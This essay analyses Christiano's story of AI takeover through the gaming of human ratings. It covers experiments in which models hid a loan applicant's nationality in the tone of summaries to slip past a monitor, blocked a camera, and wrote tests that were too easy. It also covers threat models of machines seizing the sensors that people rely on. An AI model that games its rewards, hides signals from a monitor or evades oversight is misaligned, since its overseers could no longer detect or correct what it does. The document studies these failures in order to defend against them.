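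Suppose people who want diamonds train a system to find plans that a very intelligent judge expects to produce many diamonds, and the training works perfectly. The system now cares about the judge's verdict. It makes diamonds only if that is the best way to get a good verdict, and if it can get a better one by fooling the judge, it will. Turner compares this to building a superintelligence that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can't make toasters without making diamonds. He is 95% confident that any such judge would have blind spots unrelated to what people meant to measure. There are an enormous number of possible plans, and a superintelligent system would be searching them for the judge's mistakes.

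Researchers have never found an objective that would be safe to maximise, even for a task as small as making one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Many take this as a sign that alignment is very hard, but Turner thinks it mostly suggests that researchers have been working on the wrong problem. He would train a system to care about diamonds directly, so that it has no reason to trick a judge.

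Turner's case depends on a view of training he set out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations inside a network led to it, and that trained systems won't come to value reward for its own sake as their main goal. He compares the training score to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, without wanting that to become the dog's goal. Turner thinks the brain's reward circuits shaped people's values in a similar way, but that people don't care only about setting off those circuits.

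If Turner is right, an adviser trained on hindsight ratings might come to care about its clients, or about any number of other things. Christiano partly agrees, since he also thinks faithful generalisation is unlikely. Like Christiano, Turner expects that a machine that cared only about ratings would look for ways to deceive its judges, much as the machines in the story do, so he thinks people shouldn't build one.

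Turner's objection works best for methods that simply reinforce whatever a network has just done. It is harder to apply to the benchmark, where a search program scores predicted futures with a model of human ratings and picks the best one. The program as a whole therefore optimizes for high predicted ratings while it runs, even if the networks inside it have learned something else. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, records a reply to Turner from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning.

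Much of the story requires only that developers reward whatever looks good and that deception sometimes looks good. It doesn't depend on the division between outer and inner alignment. Each time a system deceives people successfully, training strengthens whatever produced the deception. That could explain the fraudulent adviser, the faked audit and the watchdogs that give people the answers they ask for. Milder versions of this behaviour already exist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and often seem to be trying to make sloppy results look good, mostly on harder tasks.

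The end of the story, in which the machines seize the world's sensors, requires much more. A system with a loose collection of habits, some honest and some not, has no obvious reason to take part. It would have to pursue one goal in a situation its training had not covered, and plan for that goal over years. A system with an unrelated goal might well take power, but it would then have no need to keep reporting good news. The ending therefore depends on faithful generalisation, and Turner's objection weakens it more than any other part of the story.

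## Why more sensors and auditors stop working

People in the April 2021 story can afford a great many checks. Christiano said in the comments that their sensor networks and rare, expensive audits hardly slow them down. The checks fail anyway, and the reasons Christiano gives add up to an argument with five premises, though he doesn't number them:

1. People judge the machines' work by its results, because they can no longer follow the work itself.
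2. Each repair trains the machines to avoid whatever people will later find out.
3. The machines under inspection design and build the new sensors.
4. A machine can improve a sensor only by a measure that people already have.
5. Only human insight extends what people can check, and it is too slow.

Together, these premises imply that people can keep adding checks for years and still lose track of what the machines are doing. Some of the premises now have supporting evidence, and at least one is too strong as stated.

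### People judge by results

Judging by results is safe when the result is exactly what people want. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score in Go is perfectly specified, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the score can be wrong, people who can't follow a high-scoring plan can't tell whether it is a real discovery or exploits a mistake in the score.

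Some people have already stopped following the work, though for a more ordinary reason than in the story. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the engineers' output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before they go in. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of them. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

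The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that received at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. The company's target measured the faster output but not these shifts in review.

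Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. caution that these measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A company that relies on these measures is also already judging by results. The study covered one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, where such a shift would probably come early.

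Its reviewers didn't have enough time, whereas the people in the story can no longer understand what they are checking. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects lack of time alone to end human review, at least in science. AI produces text faster than people can read it, so he thinks AI will end up both writing and reviewing papers.

Experts who take the time can still judge demanding AI work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering and each wrote a paper. The researchers who had written the original papers then acted as conference reviewers, scoring the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. One agent had tried a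 few signals inside a model, found none of them useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. The reviewer immediately recognised this as a basic reasoning error, which nobody could have found by looking at the results alone.

But each of these reviewers had spent months on the same question, and reviewing took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The papers were also bad, and an expert who can find the flaws in a weak argument may be unable to judge one that is beyond him. So the premise isn't yet true of AI research in the sense used in the story, although the software company shows that people may stop reading well before the work becomes too hard for them to understand.

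### Repairs teach machines what people will find out

Suppose developers catch a system deceiving them, change its training, and then catch it less often. Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, gives three possible explanations. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at working out when people would catch it, so that it now deceives them only when they wouldn't. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had run an exceptionally sophisticated doping operation.

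The three explanations predict the same figures, so a fall in incidents doesn't show which is right. Farquhar and colleagues produced such a case in an experiment with loan applications. A language model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A second model read the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer only 70% of the time.

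After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described favourably the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the experimenters changed her nationality to English and left everything else the same, it described the same figures as a cause for concern. When they relabelled nationalities across the applications, the model's decisions became much worse, which showed that it had been relying on nationality.

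The experiment supports the premise less strongly than it appears to. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, so the penalty may not have caused the concealment. The experiment does show that a monitor can log no violations while the behavior it was meant to prevent occurs in the output it checks.

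Random audits are one possible answer. Auditors pick some of a system's decisions at random and work much harder than usual to find out whether those decisions were right. If the system gave a wrong answer that people would otherwise have believed, it gets an extra penalty. A system that can't predict which decisions will be audited has to treat all of them as risky. Karnofsky thinks even a system that is honest only when it might get caught could be useful if people audit it in enough places. Random audits still depend on auditors being able to find the right answer when they try hard.

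Another answer is to keep some checks out of training. In a discussion of the 2019 account, one critic distinguished the cheap feedback that developers use to train a system from the expensive checks they use to decide whether to deploy it. These checks can cover a much longer period, and each can cost thousands of times as much because developers need it once, not for every training example. The critic argued that a system that has never trained on a check hasn't learned to cheat on it.

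Christiano thought the difference would be smaller than that. Developers want systems that pass the expensive checks, so they will design the training to produce them, and he thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of plans that ran for a year. He also thought it was a wide-open empirical question how such systems would generalise. In the April 2021 story, people feed everything they discover back into the scores, even corrections that arrive years later. That premise would hold only in part if they kept some audits secret from the training process and didn't just retrain until a system passed. But they would have to resist using their most accurate information to improve their products.

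### The machines build the sensors

By the end of the story, machines have built the sensors and most of the networks that carry the data. Farquhar and colleagues tested a small version of this arrangement by having a language model write tests for a program and then write the program itself. The model's score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole task.

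Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, the tests might all have the same right answer, so a program that always gave that answer would pass. The model's measured score rose during training, but it did badly on thorough tests that the experimenters had kept back. They had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so that it would have something to learn, and they admit this may have affected the result.

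Adding more sensors seems like an obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on whether they fail separately, as a small calculation shows. The numbers are only an illustration and don't describe any real sensors. Suppose each of *k* sensors has a probability of 0.5 of missing some piece of tampering, and one sensor's failure tells you nothing about another's. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 to the power *k*, which for ten sensors is about 0.1%. Now suppose that 2% of the time, a shared fault disables every sensor at once. The chance that all of them miss the tampering becomes

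0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5^*k*,

which can never fall below 2%.

| Number of sensors | All miss it, no shared fault | All miss it, 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Going from ten sensors to twenty improves safety negligibly, though someone who looked only at the number of sensors would expect twenty to be a thousand times safer. Even the 2% is optimistic, because it holds only if the fault occurs by chance. In the story, machines put the weaknesses in deliberately and choose when to act, so they can wait until the shared fault is present and every sensor will miss what they do.

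By the same calculation, the money would be better spent on one extra sensor that doesn't share the fault. Even if it is no more accurate than the others, it cuts the figure for ten sensors from 2.1% to about 1%, while forty more of the old kind would leave it at 2%. People in the story would therefore do best to keep some checks that machines have no part in building, even crude ones. They can still visit a factory, but by then they can't understand what they see.

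AI reviewers of scientific papers already seem to share blind spots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Two different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. Reviewers who notice the same things probably also miss the same things, though the overlap doesn't prove it. If they do, a human adds more to a panel of AI reviewers than another AI would. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether the main techniques for making AI safe fail in the same circumstances, because combining them helps much less if they do.

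### A new sensor has to be scored by the old ones

People in the story ask a machine to invent better sensors. To train it, they have to score its designs. They might give a new camera network points for agreeing with the existing cameras, or for recording break-ins they already know about. The first method would penalize a new camera for picking up something that every existing camera had missed, and the second would give it no credit. As a result, the machine gets steadily better at designing sensors that show people what they can already see.

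The premise is too strong, because people can set up cases in which they know the answer. They can hide a weapon in a factory, see whether the inspection system finds it, and reward designs that find more. This works even if no existing sensor can detect the weapon, since the people who hid it know where it is. They can also have one AI system invent ways to fool the sensors while another tries to catch it, and may learn of tricks they would never have thought of.

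Such tests are limited because people can stage only tricks that they or their machines think of, and a machine that expects to benefit from a weakness later has a reason not to reveal it. A sensor that finds every hidden weapon might still miss a machine whose purpose nobody recognises as dangerous. The premise is more plausible if it is only that people can't train a detector for harms they can't recognise even when shown them. The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge starts from a similar difficulty but is about how to get a system to report what it knows.

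### Human insight is slow

AI can produce warnings and ideas for new checks much faster than people can, but people still have to recognise which are good.

AI agents in 2026 also had trouble with this last step. Kirgis and colleagues found that the experts' criticisms of the two AI-written papers broadly matched those from the agents' own AI reviewer. For instance, the AI reviewer had noticed that the agent hand-picked examples to suit its argument. But it listed this among many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. The agent added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have started again with better data.

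The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones and surveyed authors and reviewers about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Just 13.8% said the AI review had changed their opinion of a paper. This supports the view that human judgment still adds something, but it doesn't show that only humans can supply it. Results like these also go out of date quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, planned to repeat them with newer models.

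Whether human insight is too slow also depends on how fast everything else moves. The story's three years are at the short end of Christiano's guess, which went up to 30. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Over 30 years, people might come up with enough good ideas, even if they did so slowly.

### Watchdogs that always find something

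The story's AI watchdogs are supposed to make up for slow human thinking by explaining what people ought to fear, but they fail because of false alarms. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 of 10,000 factories are secretly building weapons. A good watchdog flags 90 of these, but it also flags 5% of the harmless ones, which makes 495 false alarms. About 15% of its alarms are true. A flagged factory is still about 15 times as likely to be building weapons as one picked at random, so investigators know where to start.

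If people reward the watchdog for every alarm that frightens them, it learns to find something frightening at every factory. It then raises an alarm at all 10,000. That includes all 100 weapons factories, but investigators know no more about which ones they are than they did before.

Rewarding AI auditors for true alarms and penalising them for false ones works as long as investigations can tell the two apart. In the story, investigations of the factories end without an answer. If people treat an unproven alarm as false, the auditor learns to report that all is well. If they treat it as possibly true and reward it, the auditor learns to raise the alarm every time. The story has both kinds of auditor, and they could be the same program under different scoring rules.

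The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had reviewers much like this. Their internal AI reviewer never recommended acceptance through many rounds of revision. An outside AI reviewer was far more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The strict reviewer was right about both papers, but because both were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had recognised their faults or would have rejected any paper.

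On a wider range of papers, AI critics did better than the story suggests. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 81.8% of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers didn't were correct, and 93.5% came with good evidence. Critics with that record are worth listening to, but the record is known only because experts could check each point, and the story is about what happens when they can't. As long as experts can check at least a random sample of the warnings, they can measure how often a watchdog is right and have no reason to ignore it.

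### Why no AI inspector exposes the plot

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why the machines in the story seem to be on the same side. The discussion then turned to inspectors, since an AI whose job is security could presumably earn an enormous reward by exposing the plot.

Christiano replied that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in a way people understood, people wouldn't need the machines to be in conflict. They would train some systems to explain risks, as they do with the watchdogs. The seizure of the sensors must therefore involve plans that don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. He suggested tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or networks of computer systems whose interactions nobody can work out. People might be unable to check a warning by simulation or experiment, because doing so would take far too many resources without leaps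 of intuition that only the machines can make. The plans might also involve new AI systems, designed by other AI systems, which people can judge only from predictions of what they will do.

An honest inspector in this world has the same problem as a watchdog. When it reports that a factory is dangerous, its warning is hard to tell apart from those of a hundred systems that report this about every factory. It may also have little incentive to report danger, if its own training would reward a perfect record too.

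An inspector as capable as the plotters would probably have more trouble convincing people of the plot than detecting it. In an exchange with Wei Dai about AI-made propaganda, Christiano said that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. By the same reasoning, the inspector should often be able to see what the plotters are doing.

It might do this by making small predictions that anyone can check. For example, it could say that a particular camera will show an empty road next Tuesday while a convoy drives past, and people could go and watch the road. After a few correct predictions, they would have good reason to believe it about things they can't check. The story only works if no inspector anywhere in the world gets a chance like this during years of preparation, or if people have stopped listening by then, which is a lot to assume. Christiano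 agreed that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

### Why not use AI debate?

In debate, the method that Wei Dai missed in the story, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute, not solve the original problem.

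If debate works, it undermines the claim that only human insight extends what people can check. A watchdog can frighten people with a vague story, but in a debate its opponent would point out the gaps. The debaters could narrow their disagreement to one line in an account book that the judge can read. The judge might then get a correct answer about a factory whose machinery he could never understand as a whole.

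When Christiano told him that developers in the story do use such methods, Dai thought the story should say what happened when they tried. He had a good point, since the failure of debate is a large assumption and the story doesn't explain it. Debate might fail because some dangers can't be broken down into pieces that a person can check. Two debaters might agree on what every part of a factory does and disagree only about what all the parts will do together in five years. The judge would then have to choose between two forecasts that he doesn't understand, and would probably choose the more persuasive debater.

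Dai expected a different failure, in which researchers would use AI to produce one improved alignment scheme after another and the last would fix in place a wrong answer to some philosophical question. Christiano thought AI systems would probably have time to solve alignment, or to help people reach a safer political order, before events became incomprehensible. He added that if AI systems couldn't solve alignment in that time, people were unlikely to solve it in advance. By 2026, developers were using AI to repair alignment failures.

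### Institutions have coped with bad measures before

The critic who told the story of Dantzig's diet in 2019 argued more broadly that whenever people invent a powerful new method, they apply it too widely, soon notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. For example, people mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, though someone writing in 1950 might have feared that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice, because nobody can calculate them. The critic asked why machine learning should be different, and saw no sign by the end of the 2010s that it was.

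One reader answered that Part I of the 2019 account applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that this has never happened. Another pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave him advice, which he was free to ignore, so he could explore the method's faults at almost no risk. A system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone sees the plan.

The same reader thought social media might already be an example. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing its users, since people with extreme opinions are more predictable. A note with the quotation adds that, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Facebook changed this some time ago. If LeCun is right, the example supports the critic as well, because a company noticed a bad measure and replaced it.

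Past successes are weak evidence about hidden problems, because nobody can count the bad measures that institutions never noticed. But the critic's argument against the early and middle parts of the April 2021 story is reasonable, because people in those parts still understand most of what goes wrong.

Christiano also doubted that real institutions would cope as well as those in his story, though he expected them to fail in a more obvious way. In another version he considered likely, everything is a mess much earlier, and people see the problems clearly but still fail to deal with them. AI systems commit fraud and steal from people everywhere, people shout at each other, and the means of correcting this break down as civilisation collapses.

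### Judging each step instead of the result

All five premises begin with people scoring outcomes. Ought, a non-profit that built AI tools for research, proposed in 2022 that developers instead supervise how a system reaches its answers. People would approve or reject each step of the work, and the system would get no reward just because the outcome looked good.

*MONA* takes its name from a method of this kind, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s*<sub>*i*</sub> learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

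*r*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*) + E[*γ* *r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*² *r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …],

which is its reward now plus the rewards it expects later. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues remove everything in the square brackets and put human foresight in its place:

*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*).

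The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing now from preparing to deceive someone later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while their method limits that incentive to the present step.

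The experimenters tested this in a simple grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked earns a little under 1 point. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can then push both blocks into the hole unseen and earn nearly twice as much. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, pushed in one block and stopped. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they did it without cheating.

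The method also worked in the two experiments with language models. The programmer wrote more varied tests and better programs, and the loan officer got the best score possible without using nationality. Neither had more human supervision than the models that learned to cheat.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the team approved a summary if a fixed copy of the model made a correct decision from it. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to it. Overseers can cause a similar problem by asking someone cleverer than themselves. If they used a prediction market to estimate how well each summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on success without saying why, and the overseers would then reward the trick without understanding it.

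The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programmer could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The adviser in the April 2021 story could still recommend a Ponzi scheme if the fund looked good to the client on the day of purchase. But it would have no reason to spend the next year arranging false audits, because it would not be rewarded for the client's later satisfaction. Most of what the machines do at the end of the story takes long preparation of this kind, so the method is most relevant to the seizure of the sensors. Even there, it only removes the reward for scheming, and a system that had acquired a goal of its own might scheme anyway.

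The method also requires an overseer who can judge a single step. People could make the steps smaller as systems became more capable, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small the steps would have to be for a system far beyond human ability. And an agent that takes only steps people can see the point of would probably never have played AlphaGo's 37th move. So Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think more monitoring is enough, but say developers may need it later.

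In the story, developers would be under great pressure not to use it. The better programmer in the experiment had the lower measured score, and only the tests the experimenters had held back showed that its programs were better. A client choosing between two financial advisers has no such tests. He sees two account balances, and an adviser that is willing to fake its balance will usually show the higher one.

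## How people lose control while life improves

In the April 2021 story, the new homes and the better health and schooling are real, at least until the machines seize the sensors. But people lose control, which no statistic in the story measures. Control here means being able to notice that something is wrong, understand it, and change it.

People first lose the ability to understand what is happening. They can no longer follow a factory plan or an investment, and start judging both by results. They still notice failures at this stage, but late. The narrator discovers the Ponzi scheme only when trying to withdraw the money. People stop being able to notice problems when they can't tell the watchdogs' true warnings from the false ones. Crude ways of changing things remain available longest. Someone who doesn't know what a factory makes can't repair it, but can still cut off the power.

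| Stage | Can people notice a problem? | Can they understand it? | Can they change course? | How life is going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early boom | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Many people are making a lot of money |
| Judging by results | Yes, after the damage | Less and less | Yes | Accounts grow and products sell well |
| Last chance to stop | Often | Only in outline | Yes, at the price of military irrelevance | Beautiful homes and excellent products |
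| Failing watchdogs | Hardly | No | In small ways at most | People are healthier, happier and better educated |
| Sensors seized | No | No | No | Every report is good |

In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano also focuses on human understanding. He accepts that a system might scheme to outmanoeuvre people, but he thinks the most likely danger is a world in which very few humans understand the domains that matter most.

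Reported happiness is a poor guide to whether people are losing control. Christiano told Filan about a related worry, that AI will change how people think about what they want. A society that goes down a bad path in this way ends up happy with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to point out the mistake.

Losing control isn't always harmful. A patient under anaesthetic can't notice, understand or change anything for several hours, but usually benefits because the surgeon is trying to help. The machines in the story try to protect their ratings, whereas Christiano thinks people will come through the transition to a machine-run economy safely only if some AI systems look out for human interests throughout.

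### Is this different from trusting a central bank?

Most citizens can't follow how a central bank sets interest rates, yet few feel they have lost control of their country. A reader could fairly ask why the people in the story are worse off.

A citizen who doesn't understand monetary policy can still see prices in the shops and whether her neighbours have work, without asking the central bank. She can also rely on the thousands of economists who do understand it, some of whom work for newspapers, trade unions or opposition parties that would gain by exposing a mistake. If enough voters are angry, legislators can change the bank's mandate or its governor, and the bank can't stop them by force.

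Later in the story, people have no outside experts to rely on, because academics can't follow the machines' work either and the inspectors are machines that also learned from ratings. So the useful test is whether someone who would profit from finding a fault could find it without relying on the institution under suspicion. A central bank passes this test, but the automated factories stop passing it at some point in the middle of the story.

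One commenter thought the story read much like the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, with "AI" in place of "complex financial product". Investors held products that referred to other products, even specialists admitted they didn't fully understand them, and few people minded while the money came in. For a while, most experts and ordinary citizens didn't notice the danger. But the losses then became impossible to miss, and governments still had the power to respond. The story goes beyond 2008 only when the machines can keep the losses out of the record. Until then, it describes a worse version of a familiar problem, which helps explain why people are slow to treat it as an emergency.

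### Why nobody stops

A country that halts alone becomes militarily irrelevant, and the machines can produce good forecasts that show this. But the forecasts only predict what people will observe, and the disaster at the end never appears on camera. Even an accurate forecast therefore makes halting look worse than continuing, because it includes the loss of military power but not the disaster.

Regulation has the same bias. People in the story avoid rules that would make them less competitive. They can measure that loss, but they can't measure how much control a rule would preserve. So a rule that added cameras could pass easily, while one that required factories to stay simple enough for human inspectors would probably fail.

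Better warnings might not be enough, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries each get 2 points if both keep racing and 1.5 if both halt, since halting gives up real benefits. If only one halts, it gets 1 and its rival gets 3. Whether one country races or both do, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and then everyone gets 0.

If the rival is racing, a country gets 2(1 − *q*) by racing too and 1 − *q* by halting. Racing is better at every value of *q* below 1, because halting alone gives up the benefits and leaves the danger in place. Both countries would prefer a joint halt to a joint race once

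1.5 > 2(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above 25%. But a country that secretly races while its rival halts gets 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 1.5 until *q* reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50%, both countries want the agreement and both are tempted to break it, so each needs a way to check on the other.

The result changes if halting alone makes the world safer, for instance by giving everyone more time. When *q* is 60%, halting alone is worthwhile if it cuts the risk below 20%. People in the story never weigh this, because nothing in their records suggests that *q* is high.

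Christiano also gave Filan a more ordinary reason. Many people would be vaguely worried that AI systems might all fail together, but they would have nothing specific to ask for. If they just told companies to be scared and perhaps do less, each company would answer that if it held back, someone else would do the same thing worse.

Filan asked why anyone would do something "so transparently silly" as repeatedly applying repairs that predictably failed to rule out the worst outcome. Christiano replied that it might not look silly. He gave the example of an employee who wants good performance reviews over the next five years. The employee has never done anything bad, and every bad thing his employer can think of would come to light within that time. Whether the employee could do something worse is a hard empirical question, and Christiano said it might remain one even when people are dead.

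### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies also compete, and in 2026 two of the leaders held back some training. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

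OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, found its cause and changed something, so they had control in all three senses. But their ability to notice problems was less secure than this suggests. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

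Anthropic's delay followed in November. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to guard the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his account. Amodei called the delay very substantial because he estimated that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models nearly always trail them by a year at most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

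These events count against the simplest version of the story's claim, that competitors never stop. The tone had also changed more broadly. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

Still, neither pause was long enough to make a company lose its place in the race, by Amodei's own estimate of the gaps. He also rejects a general halt for much the same reasons as the people in the story. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI has great benefits. Amodei adds that he thinks AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though this has not yet been tested.

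Outsiders would have trouble checking a pause. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus also mentioned the delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic hopes to spread good practice by example while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

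Firmer commitments have been harder to get. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic was easing its safety restrictions to avoid slowing development, and the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In September, leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House to police themselves, as the Associated Press reported. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

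The Chinese version of that article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes the obstacles to a slowdown. President Trump was sceptical about calls for one. An agreement between competitors to slow down might count as a cartel, and OpenAI asked legislators whether it would be legal. OpenAI's leaders also proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve. Their first test for raising it would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

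A preference for voluntary accords is weak evidence for the story's rule that people accept regulation only when it doesn't reduce competitiveness, because a government that dislikes regulation or doubts the danger would also prefer them. The companies paused while their staff could still find and explain a configuration error. That shows some willingness to stop at that stage, but not what people would do once they no longer understood what had gone wrong.

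### Why the changes can't be rolled back

OpenAI could suspend its training for 11 days because the rest of the economy didn't depend on it. Christiano told Filan that the situation would be different once machines did nearly all the important thinking. He compared a misaligned system to a bad employee, but in a world of 10 billion people, there might be 100 billion such employees.

People who wanted to take work back from AI would need someone or something else to do it. If no alternative were nearly as efficient, any person or company that opted out alone would lose by it, even if everyone would gain by opting out together.

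People might also be unsure whether things were going badly until it was too late. An owner can replace an ordinary employee who embezzles money, but Christiano's AI employees might have seized the means of choosing a replacement. They would greatly outnumber people and wouldn't want the changes reversed.

The economic loss from going back also grows quickly. Christiano sketched a deliberately unrealistic model in which humans and AI are interchangeable, human output grows by a few percent a year and AI output doubles each year. If each produces half of the total today, switching off the AI would cut output by half. Three years later, AI would produce about eight times as much as people, so switching it off would cut output by nearly 90%. Christiano's actual guess was that AI would make human labour obsolete one to five years after it doubled human productivity. A society that waited for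 a few years of evidence before deciding could find the loss too large to accept.

### Coordination or alignment

Critch leans towards better cooperation, which looks like the remedy if people carry on because their rivals do. Christiano leans towards the machines' motives. If the machines are dangerous because each will deceive its owner for a good rating, the remedy looks like better machines.

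In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells his own story of an extinction that no single human or machine causes. In the comments, Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders would not simply explain to the board what was going wrong.

Critch replied that the board would already have given up such meetings. At first, the machine meets the board regularly so the board can correct it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch named antitrust law as one obstacle, five years before OpenAI put its question to legislators.

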